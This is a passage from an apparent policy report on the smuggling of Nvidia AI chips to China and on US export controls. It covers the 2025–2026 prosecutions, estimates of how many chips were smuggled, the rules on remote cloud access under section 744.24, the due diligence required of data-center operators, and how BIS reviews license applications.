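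The payments were more suspicious than the shipping papers. EarthMade, a computer reseller, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving other people's goods, so these two were probably buying for someone else.

A seller who overlooks such a clue has not necessarily broken the law. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs of possible diversion that companies are supposed to investigate. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a "knowledge" standard limits a company's liability for the end use of its exports. Nvidia and the server manufacturer could therefore both comply with the law while the servers went to China. False end-user statements are so useful to smugglers because anyone further up the chain who honestly believes them has a defense.

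### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The Lui case is one of several that the Justice Department has brought since August 2025. The table omits the largest case, which concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer and centers on a faked inspection.

| Case | Made public | Goods | Transit points named | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, near Los Angeles | August 2025 | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars, October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia | Criminal complaint |
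| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; authorities stopped ten supercomputers with H100s, and 50 H200s | Malaysia, Thailand | Indictment |
| Hao Global, Houston | December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, exported or nearly so, October 2024 to May 2025 | Hong Kong | Guilty pleas |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, same investigation | December 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, no separate value given | Hong Kong | Criminal charges |
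| Two Americans and a Hong Kong national | March 2026 | Servers with Nvidia GPUs | Thailand | Indictment |
| EarthMade Computer, near Los Angeles | October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million, 2023 to 2024 | Malaysia, Singapore | Indictment |

The Houston case is the best established. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. KEDT (2025), a public radio station in Texas, reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, told reporters Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and called Hsu's conviction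 the first in an AI diversion case. The $160 million total includes attempted shipments, so the value of the goods that reached China was probably lower.

Yuan and Gong had been accused but not convicted when the department announced the Houston pleas. Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly ran a scheme in which buyers claimed that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license, and workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company that, unlike Hao Global, was large and established. He allegedly helped organize inspectors for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed that the inspectors should not mention China. After the authorities detained a shipment, he also allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get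 it back.

In the much smaller Tampa case, four people used Janford Realtor as a front between September 2023 and November 2025, according to the indictment summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Janford never took part in a real-estate transaction. Fortune (2025) reported that three of the four allegedly looked for customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company. The fourth, Brian Raymond, owned an electronics company in Alabama that supplied the GPUs. The group received at least $3.89 million from China. The charges include export violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison each, as well as smuggling and money laundering.

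In the ALX case, investigators compared export records with payments. ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of those companies paid it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. If the complaint is accurate about the records, the shipping documents misidentified the customers.

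There is less evidence about who ends up using the chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui "allegedly sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. But according to Kovar's account of the charges, the 27 servers went to a "China-based buyer", which could be a government body or an ordinary company. Prosecutors do not need to identify the final user to prove that someone exported a chip without a license, so these cases often do not show where the chips went after they entered China.

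The Super Micro case is larger than all the others combined. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw and other defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, but Willy Sun, a broker in the case, signed a plea agreement in November 2026.

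Other governments have brought cases too. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on August 24, 2026, and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight GPUs a server, that would be about 600 chips. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases by December 1, 2026. Those cases had produced guilty pleas and judgments, but the court in one had excluded key evidence, so a jury may never hear some of the allegations in full.

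### What the schemes have in common

In every case in the table, someone put at least one company between the American seller and the Chinese customer, and the paperwork did not identify the customer. A front company inside the United States has an advantage because a domestic sale needs no export license. A supplier in Alabama can sell GPUs to a company in Florida without filing anything about China.

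The intermediaries were often new or had no obvious reason to buy AI chips. ALX's owners founded it shortly after the October 2022 controls began, and Janford had the name of a property company. A careful seller should have found either odd. But looking for such signs would not have caught EarthMade, a working reseller that advertised Super Micro servers and Nvidia products, or Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board. Checking mainly for new companies will catch amateurs but miss established industry insiders, who can also move far more hardware.

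False descriptions of the goods appear in several cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu shipped GPUs as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The papers in Gong's case allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. If the declared destination requires no license, smugglers can describe the chips accurately and lie only about the customer. This made Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand attractive. Prosecutors in the ALX case noted that exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licenses at the time, and BIS has since extended the requirement to all three countries.

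A license requirement will make false papers riskier, because an official has to review the transaction before the chips leave. It will not stop a buyer who already has a license, or is exempt from needing one, from lying about its plans. It also does nothing about front companies in the United States until they try to export.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At the price of Lui's servers, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.9 billion.

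The range is wide because any estimate has to start from the known deals and allow for those that haven't been discovered. Suppose that journalists and prosecutors have found deals involving 20,000 chips. If that is half of all smuggled chips, the total is 40,000, but if it is a twentieth, the total is 400,000. Both assumptions are plausible, and no one has a good way to choose between them. The count of known deals may also be too high, because two reporters may hear of the same shipment from different people, and dealers may offer chips they don't have.

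Later court cases suggest that the bottom of the range, 10,000 GPUs, is too low. The $176 million that EarthMade received in the first ten months of 2024 would buy about 5,000 GPUs at $35,000 each. If most of that money paid for restricted servers that went to China, EarthMade, a single reseller near Los Angeles, accounted for half of the 10,000. The allegation may be wrong, and some of the money may have paid for other equipment, but Hao Global and ALX were also shipping in 2024.

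The cases cannot provide a total themselves. Dennis adds four of them and gets roughly $974 million, but the four figures measure different things:

- The $510 million in the Super Micro case is the value of servers allegedly diverted during a few weeks, although the Southeast Asian buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
- The $300 million for EarthMade is the alleged value of smuggled servers over two years.
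- The $160 million for Hao Global includes attempted exports.
- The $3.89 million for Janford is the money the group received, not the value of the chips.

The sum gives only a rough idea of scale. At $35,000 per GPU, it would buy about 28,000 chips, spread over more than two years.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. At $35,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips, or roughly 115,000 a year at that pace. Many of the chips were newer, more expensive models, so the true rate was probably lower, but it is still closer to Grunewald and Fist's earlier median than to their minimum.

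The Super Micro indictment covers part of the same period. If prosecutors are right, one scheme moved goods worth about half the newspaper's $1 billion figure in a few weeks. Smuggling may have depended heavily on a single channel that spring, but it seems more likely that the total was well above $1 billion, since the newspaper's figure was a minimum and other groups were active.

These numbers are large for a criminal trade but modest compared with what Chinese AI companies need. They also combine chips with very different computing power. By TPP, one B200 is worth about seven A100s, so the 400 A100s in the Tampa case had about as much computing power as 55 B200s. Counting computing power would be more useful than counting chips, but the court papers often leave out the chip model.

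### Smuggled chips at DeepSeek

The most specific claims about a Chinese developer concern DeepSeek. In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that the company was using banned Nvidia chips to develop its next model. Its unnamed sources said these included thousands of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. They said smugglers had installed the servers in data centers outside China, waited for them to pass inspection, then taken them apart and shipped the pieces to China.

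Two days later John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, repeated the claim in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that DeepSeek "is now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" to keep training its models. For this claim, the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), cites only a Bloomberg article about The Information's report. In its headline, Bloomberg said only that DeepSeek "uses" banned chips. DeepSeek also had older Nvidia chips, so it could have used smuggled ones without depending on them. Moolenaar was arguing against the sale of H200s to China, and the claim that DeepSeek depended on smuggled chips supported his argument.

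Nvidia said at the time that it had received no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and that smuggling of this kind seemed far-fetched, but that it pursued any tip it received. Three months later, prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged that smugglers had set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. This allegation makes the method much more plausible, but it does not confirm the story about DeepSeek.

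In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. The official may have had independent evidence or may have relied on the same information as the earlier sources. Neither report came with a document that outsiders could check. DeepSeek has probably had some banned chips, but it is not known how many or how much they contributed to its models.

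### What Nvidia has said about diversion

Smugglers can use the same freight companies as everyone else, so the weight of an AI system is poor evidence that it isn't being smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited weight in May 2025, when he told journalists in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons. Hsu has since admitted to smuggling that was under way that month, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers over a period of weeks that ended at about the time Huang spoke.

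Nvidia became more careful once the prosecutions began. After the two indictments of March 2026, it said its checks had worked because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. But a smuggler who fails Nvidia's checks can still buy chips from a buyer who passed them. Janford allegedly got its chips from a company in Alabama, and Hsu bought his from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Dennis.

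When Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed, a large chip buyer in Singapore, or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang said he believed, "regretfully", that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He said that Nvidia sells to computer companies, whose servers then pass to data centers and clouds, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way.

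This reversed what he had said in Taipei. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying, because the smuggling had already been front-page news when he denied it. She was right that evidence was public, but it is harder to establish whether Huang knew his statement was false. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

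Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more guarded than his answer to Scott. He says only that he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This could be true even if tens of thousands of chips had gone to China, because it covers only direct customers and only what Nvidia believed about them. He also writes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

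Two days earlier, on December 1, Huang had made a broader claim, telling two House committees that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" (Hanson, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, 2026). At the Senate hearing, he instead said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which describes his past opinion and could be true even if that opinion was wrong. On December 8, prosecutors alleged in a new version of the Super Micro indictment that the defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

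Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since tighter controls would reduce its sales. But Huang's explanation of why the company cannot tell who ends up using its chips is consistent with the court cases. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was difficult to know the end users "because obviously they're not my customers". Nvidia could ask its customers for more information, but the answers would come from the same people who write the end-user statements.

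### Large, state-backed buyers

The smuggling cases are weak evidence that G42 would ship chips to China. A company like Hao Global has no data center, reputation or future orders to protect, though its owner may go to prison if investigators find it. A state-backed company such as G42 has a use for the chips at home and will need American chips for many years. If it resold one shipment and the US government found out, it could lose every later one, and its own government would have a diplomatic problem.

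The American cases are also weak evidence that it would not. American prosecutors are best at finding schemes that leave traces in the United States, such as warehouses, bank transfers and phones that agents can seize. A sale from a Taiwanese factory to a foreign company with its own logistics leaves fewer such traces. If a government approved the diversion, its police would not help investigate. The absence of a state-backed buyer from these cases may therefore reflect the limits of prosecutors' reach as much as how such buyers behave.

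A company's size is not much reassurance by itself. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, far more than any of the shell companies handled, and prosecutors allege that its executives helped prepare the false records. It was a repeat customer with an interest in future supply, but that did not prevent the alleged diversion. G42 might be different because it is backed by a government that has its own reasons to keep Washington's trust.

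But that government also has reasons to keep China's friendship, and not everyone who works in a data center shares its incentives. A dishonest manager or contractor who removed 1,000 GPUs from a facility with 100,000 would take 1% of them, which is two and a half times as many chips as the Tampa group allegedly got to China. The company's leaders might know nothing about it. Leaders who wanted to help a Chinese partner would have little reason to smuggle chips, because the partner could use the same chips over a network.

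## Can a barred company use the chips without moving them?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. It can still rent them in limited numbers. A small customer pays by the hour through an ordinary cloud account. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks, so a customer training one usually signs a contract for a fixed block of servers. Sometimes the operator buys the servers only after it has the contract.

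A barred company that trains a model abroad can easily take it back to China. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The company can then run the model on whatever chips it has there, and its engineers take their experience to the next project.

When a company rents chips, the operator can cut it off at any time, and it has to put its data on someone else's machines. A Chinese weapons laboratory would be reluctant to upload classified files to a server in Malaysia. But it could wait for a commercial company with no military business to train a general-purpose model on rented chips abroad, then adapt that model for military use at home with far fewer chips.

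The law did not stop barred companies from renting computing power remotely because BIS did not count such rentals as exports, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In 2025, Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to amend the underlying statute so that export controls cover remote access. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

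### Chinese customers in foreign data centers

Journalists have documented rentals of very different sizes. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s, which it bought through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters found the purchase in public tender documents.

In a much larger case, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives packed in suitcases. The drives held a total of 4.8 petabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and planned to train a model there and bring it back to China. At eight GPUs per server, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips.

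In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. The customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. In March 2026 the Journal reported a bigger project, in which ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

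These figures describe what companies bought, rented or planned, which may be more than they used. None of the reports shows the Chinese military using the chips. The deals do show that renting was a normal way for Chinese companies to get computing power, and that a single contract could involve more chips than most of the smuggling cases did.

In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Moonshot might exaggerate its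 dependence to argue against the controls, but if the estimate is roughly right, renting cut its development time by about half.

### How section 744.24 works

The new control took effect on November 19, 2026, as section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS made the license for the chip depend on whom the data center serves, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export.

Suppose an operator in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from an American supplier and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Before the rule, the order would not have needed a license, because Norway is not a restricted destination and the operator is Norwegian. Now it needs one if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that falls under the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster put the limit at 12 million aggregate TPP. A thousand H100s come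 to 15.8 million, which is over the limit.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier who has seen a contract between the operator and the Hangzhou company clearly has knowledge. A supplier who has read about the contract in a newspaper and decided not to ask might have it too. But if the operator convincingly lies that all its customers are Norwegian, the supplier has not broken the rule, though the operator may have.

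The rule covers direct or indirect access "to or for" the Chinese company. The operator cannot avoid it by renting the chips to a reseller in Oslo that it knows will pass the access on to Hangzhou. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it either. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster note that this exemption does not apply here.

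BIS counts two sites together if they are "linked data centers", meaning they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator put 500 H100s in Oslo and 500 in Bergen, each site would have only 7.9 million TPP, but linking them this way would put the combined total over the limit. If the company ran the two sites separately, each would have its own limit.

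The operator may also start out with Norwegian customers and rent 1,000 H100s to the Hangzhou company a year later. No chip has moved, but the change of use now requires a license. Without this requirement, operators could avoid licensing by taking on Chinese customers after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, responsible for getting the license.

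Data centers that provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests the main threat is the loss of future chips, which matters far more to an operator that wants to expand than to one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out.

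The one exception based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exception could be hard to police because ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains leading language models, and both can use the same GPUs. An operator would have to know what the chips were computing or trust the customer.

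The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, which depends on the exporter filing reports, applies only to the separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer is still subject to section 744.24.

The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover the use of chips inside the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centers under both Trump and Biden. American investigators can at least get a court order for a data center in Virginia, which they cannot do in Johor. But the Chinese customer gets the same trained model from either place, so treating the Virginia data center as harmless is odd.

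BIS reviews license applications under section 744.24 case by case, but an application to ship B200s to a Chinese company's own data center faces a presumption of denial. Renting the most powerful chips therefore remains legally easier than buying them, even above the limit.

### What the limit amounts to

Dividing the limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips needed to reach it. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

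It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, lists 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity. That is 13,500 trillion per chip, for a TPP of 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. The 8-bit figure gives a TPP of only 36,000, but BIS counts the highest result.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Servers of eight |
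|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

A B300 uses up the limit one and a half times as fast as a B200, but it is hardly faster for training at 8 or 16 bits, as many companies do. Those companies would do better to rent the B200.

The larger rentals described earlier would all have needed a license. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have been about three times the limit if they held H100s. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have been about seven times the limit, and ByteDance's planned cluster more than a hundred times. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account would have been far below it.

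TPP is a speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. Someone who rents 800 H100s for a day is over the limit, while someone who rents 700 for a year is not, despite using about 320 times as much computing.

It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power used by several Chinese customers at one site, though a cautious operator would. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from one operator, each firm is far below the limit under the first reading, but the data center is above it under the second.

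A Chinese developer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be of limited use for training a single model, because the chips must constantly exchange data and links between distant data centers are slow. But it would work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users' requests. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond roughly this way, by training in China and running models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

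### What operators can learn about their customers

A data-center operator now has to know much more than whether a customer pays its bills. BIS requires "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. In practice the operator needs answers to these questions:

- Where do the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters?
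- Does anyone in China or another D:5 country own part of the customer, or control it in some other way?
- Will the customer use the computing power itself or pass it on, and if so, to whom?
- How many chips will it use, counting all linked sites?
- If it claims the recommender exception, what will the chips actually do?

A Chinese investor with a 30% stake would not usually make a Singaporean customer subject to the headquarters test. The operator still has to know about the investor, because a minority owner may control the company through a contract or the board, or be the real user of the chips.

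Ownership can be hard to establish. According to the Wall Street Journal, the employer of the engineers with the suitcases first rented its servers through a Singaporean subsidiary, and later through a company registered in Malaysia with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The headquarters test applies to the company at the top of the ownership chain, but the operator has to identify that company, and many offshore registers do not publish shareholders' names. BIS acknowledged the problem in a separate rule on affiliates of listed companies, now suspended, where it warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", as quoted by the compliance-data company Kharon.

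Once a customer has an account, the operator's own records provide some further checks.

| Record | What it can reveal | How a customer can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity papers and company registers | Legal name, directors and direct owners | Nominee directors or shareholders, who lend their names to the real owner |
| Bills and payments | How many chips the account rents, and who pays | A reseller that pays from its own bank account |
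| Login records | The country from which users connect | A relay in another country, or staff who travel to the site |
| Usage logs | How many chips worked on one job, and for how long | Several accounts, or several operators |

Usage logs are probably the most useful of these for finding a large training run. A training run keeps hundreds of chips near full load for weeks, with heavy data traffic between them, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. If a Malaysian software company with 20 employees runs 1,000 GPUs at full load for two months, the operator has good reason to ask who the work is for. The logs don't show this, and many large customers rent machines without any of the operator's software on them, which leaves the operator able to see little except electricity use and network traffic.

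A resold account is harder to detect because the operator sees only the reseller, whose papers, payments and headquarters may all be genuine. Amazon's customer file, for example, could have contained only the name of Shenzhen University's intermediary. In the suitcase example, login records would also have been misleading, because the engineers had travelled to Malaysia with the data.

Operators can reduce this problem by making resellers disclose their customers and submit to audits. Many will not want to, since a reseller that keeps a thousand GPUs in use is a valuable customer. The broad definition of knowledge gives operators a reason to ask anyway, but this works only if someone outside the data center finds out what they ignored. BIS cannot directly see an operator's logs, so the system is least effective when the operator's owners want to help the Chinese customer.

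### The dispute over the rule

Supporters see the control as overdue. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that "China has been exploiting for years". BIS calls it a "logical extension" of the existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a license to own a thousand chips in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let it use a thousand of someone else's chips there without one.

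Lawyers object more to BIS's account of the old requirements than to the new one. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. The disagreement may depend on the word "for" in the headquarters test. Arguably, a cluster built to order for a Chinese tenant was always "for" that tenant, even if a Malaysian company owned it. But operators had invested based on BIS's earlier position on cloud computing.

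The operators have the better argument for ordinary cloud services, where the chips serve many customers. Their argument is weaker in a case like INF Tech's, if the operator bought the chips with one Chinese customer in mind. BIS's 90-day deadline also casts some doubt on the idea that the earlier arrangements were illegal, because an agency would not normally give people three months to apply for permission to continue a violation.

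The rule could be expensive for operators in partner states. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion worth of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in little more than two weeks after the rule came out, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The figure includes both contracts that may resume under a license and contracts that are gone for good. Operators also have to pay for ownership research on all their large customers, most of which have no connection to China. Arguably, most of the lost business was the access that BIS meant to restrict, so the large figure is partly a sign that the rule is working. But the loss would still hurt a Malaysian company that borrowed money to build a data center when the business was lawful.

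The choice of countries for the separate shipping license has also drawn criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion. The smuggling cases described earlier support the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but Indonesia and Brazil are not named in any of them. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but without public evidence, the Indonesian and Brazilian governments have reason to feel that they are being restricted because of smuggling in other countries.

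The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This does not make the rule wrong, but the announcement reads as if BIS is distancing itself from a rule for which it will have to handle applications and investigate violations.

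Another concern is that Chinese companies will turn to Chinese chips. A developer that cannot rent Nvidia's hardware has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gives that supplier revenue and a demanding customer who helps improve its software. Data centers in Southeast Asia could also install Chinese chips for their Chinese customers, since section 744.24 applies only to chips under US jurisdiction. American companies could lose part of the market over ten years as a result.

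The argument is weaker over the next year or two. The Chinese government already wants its companies to use domestic chips, and those companies probably would not have rented chips in Malaysia if they could get enough good ones at home. Moonshot's reported fear of a much slower release schedule also suggests that good domestic chips are in short supply. The rule will probably slow Chinese developers down for a while and make Chinese chips better in the long run. How to weigh these effects depends on how much a delay of a year or two is worth, which depends on how fast AI is advancing.

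Some of the demand may also go to smugglers. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that is about a million chips, far above Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 for 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things. But if even half of SemiAnalysis's total has reached China, a Chinese company that loses its rented servers can turn to a large black market.

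Critics can argue on two grounds that the limit is too low. A Chinese carmaker that trains driver-assistance software in Europe, or a game company that runs characters for foreign players, could need more than 28 B300 servers. Neither runs a recommender system, but both would have to wait for a license they might not get. The limit also looks low compared with the computing used to train the leading AI models. 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for training, would take more than ten years to reach the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

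But useful models need much less. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours to train on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. On 760 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore have trained V3 abroad without exceeding the limit. Many military uses need even less. For example, adapting an existing model to recognize ships or sort intercepted messages can take a few dozen chips.

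The limit therefore makes more sense as a way to slow China's leading developers than to deny computing power to its army. Cutting it to a tenth would do little to change this, because operators would have to investigate every customer with ten H100 servers, but a military laboratory that needed only five could still rent them.

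## How are buyers vetted before chips are shipped?

To get chips, an operator that plans to hide its Chinese customers has to satisfy the seller and, in many countries, the US government. Both rely heavily on what the buyer tells them.

### The path of a license application

Suppose a server maker in California wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data-center operator in Johor, Malaysia. The company applies through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system, describing the chips, their number and value, and what the buyer will use them for. It also has to name everyone who will buy, forward, receive or use the chips. BIS estimates that its standard form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, though the supporting documents for an AI cluster would take much longer.

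BIS has nine days to check a license application and send it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline loses its chance to object. Reviewers compare the names on the application with government lists and intelligence. They can also request a pre-license check, in which American officials abroad visit the buyer.

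If the departments disagree, the dispute can go through four stages, under an executive order from 1995:

| Stage | Members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from the four departments | The chair, from Commerce, decides after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote |
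| President | | Decides alone |

The order allows 90 days for all of this, not counting some delays, such as the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

Commerce can approve an export that the other three departments oppose, because the Operating Committee's chair does not need a majority. The other departments have five days to appeal, but a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal, which probably discourages appeals over routine sales.

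Commerce has reportedly used this power for sales to China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff in 2026 to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200. Two of the three unnamed sources said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Overriding those objections would not necessarily have broken the procedure. It is not publicly known whether the other departments appealed.

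The review policy determines how strong a case the applicant has to make. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade officials to make an exception, and few can. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a specific reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default answer, so officials weigh the buyer, the quantity and the risk of diversion each time. Because these decisions depend on officials' judgment, new leadership at BIS can change the results without changing the rules.

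Before refusing a license, BIS tells the applicant why and gives it 20 days to respond. BIS can also approve the sale with conditions, such as a cap on the number of chips, regular reports or a ban on certain users. Microsoft's 2024 license for the UAE excluded the staff of organizations headquartered in China. BIS can require the exporter to pass the conditions on to the buyer in writing, but the exporter has usually handed over the chips by the time a condition matters. Microsoft, unusually, was going to run the data center itself.

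### What sellers have to check

A seller has to screen its customers even when it needs no license. Until the license requirement for Malaysia took effect in November 2026, only the seller had to check most Malaysian buyers before shipment.

The seller compares the buyer's name with the Entity List and other government lists, which software can do in seconds. This catches a listed company that orders under its own name, but not one that orders through a newly founded company. The seller also has to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and look for red flags.

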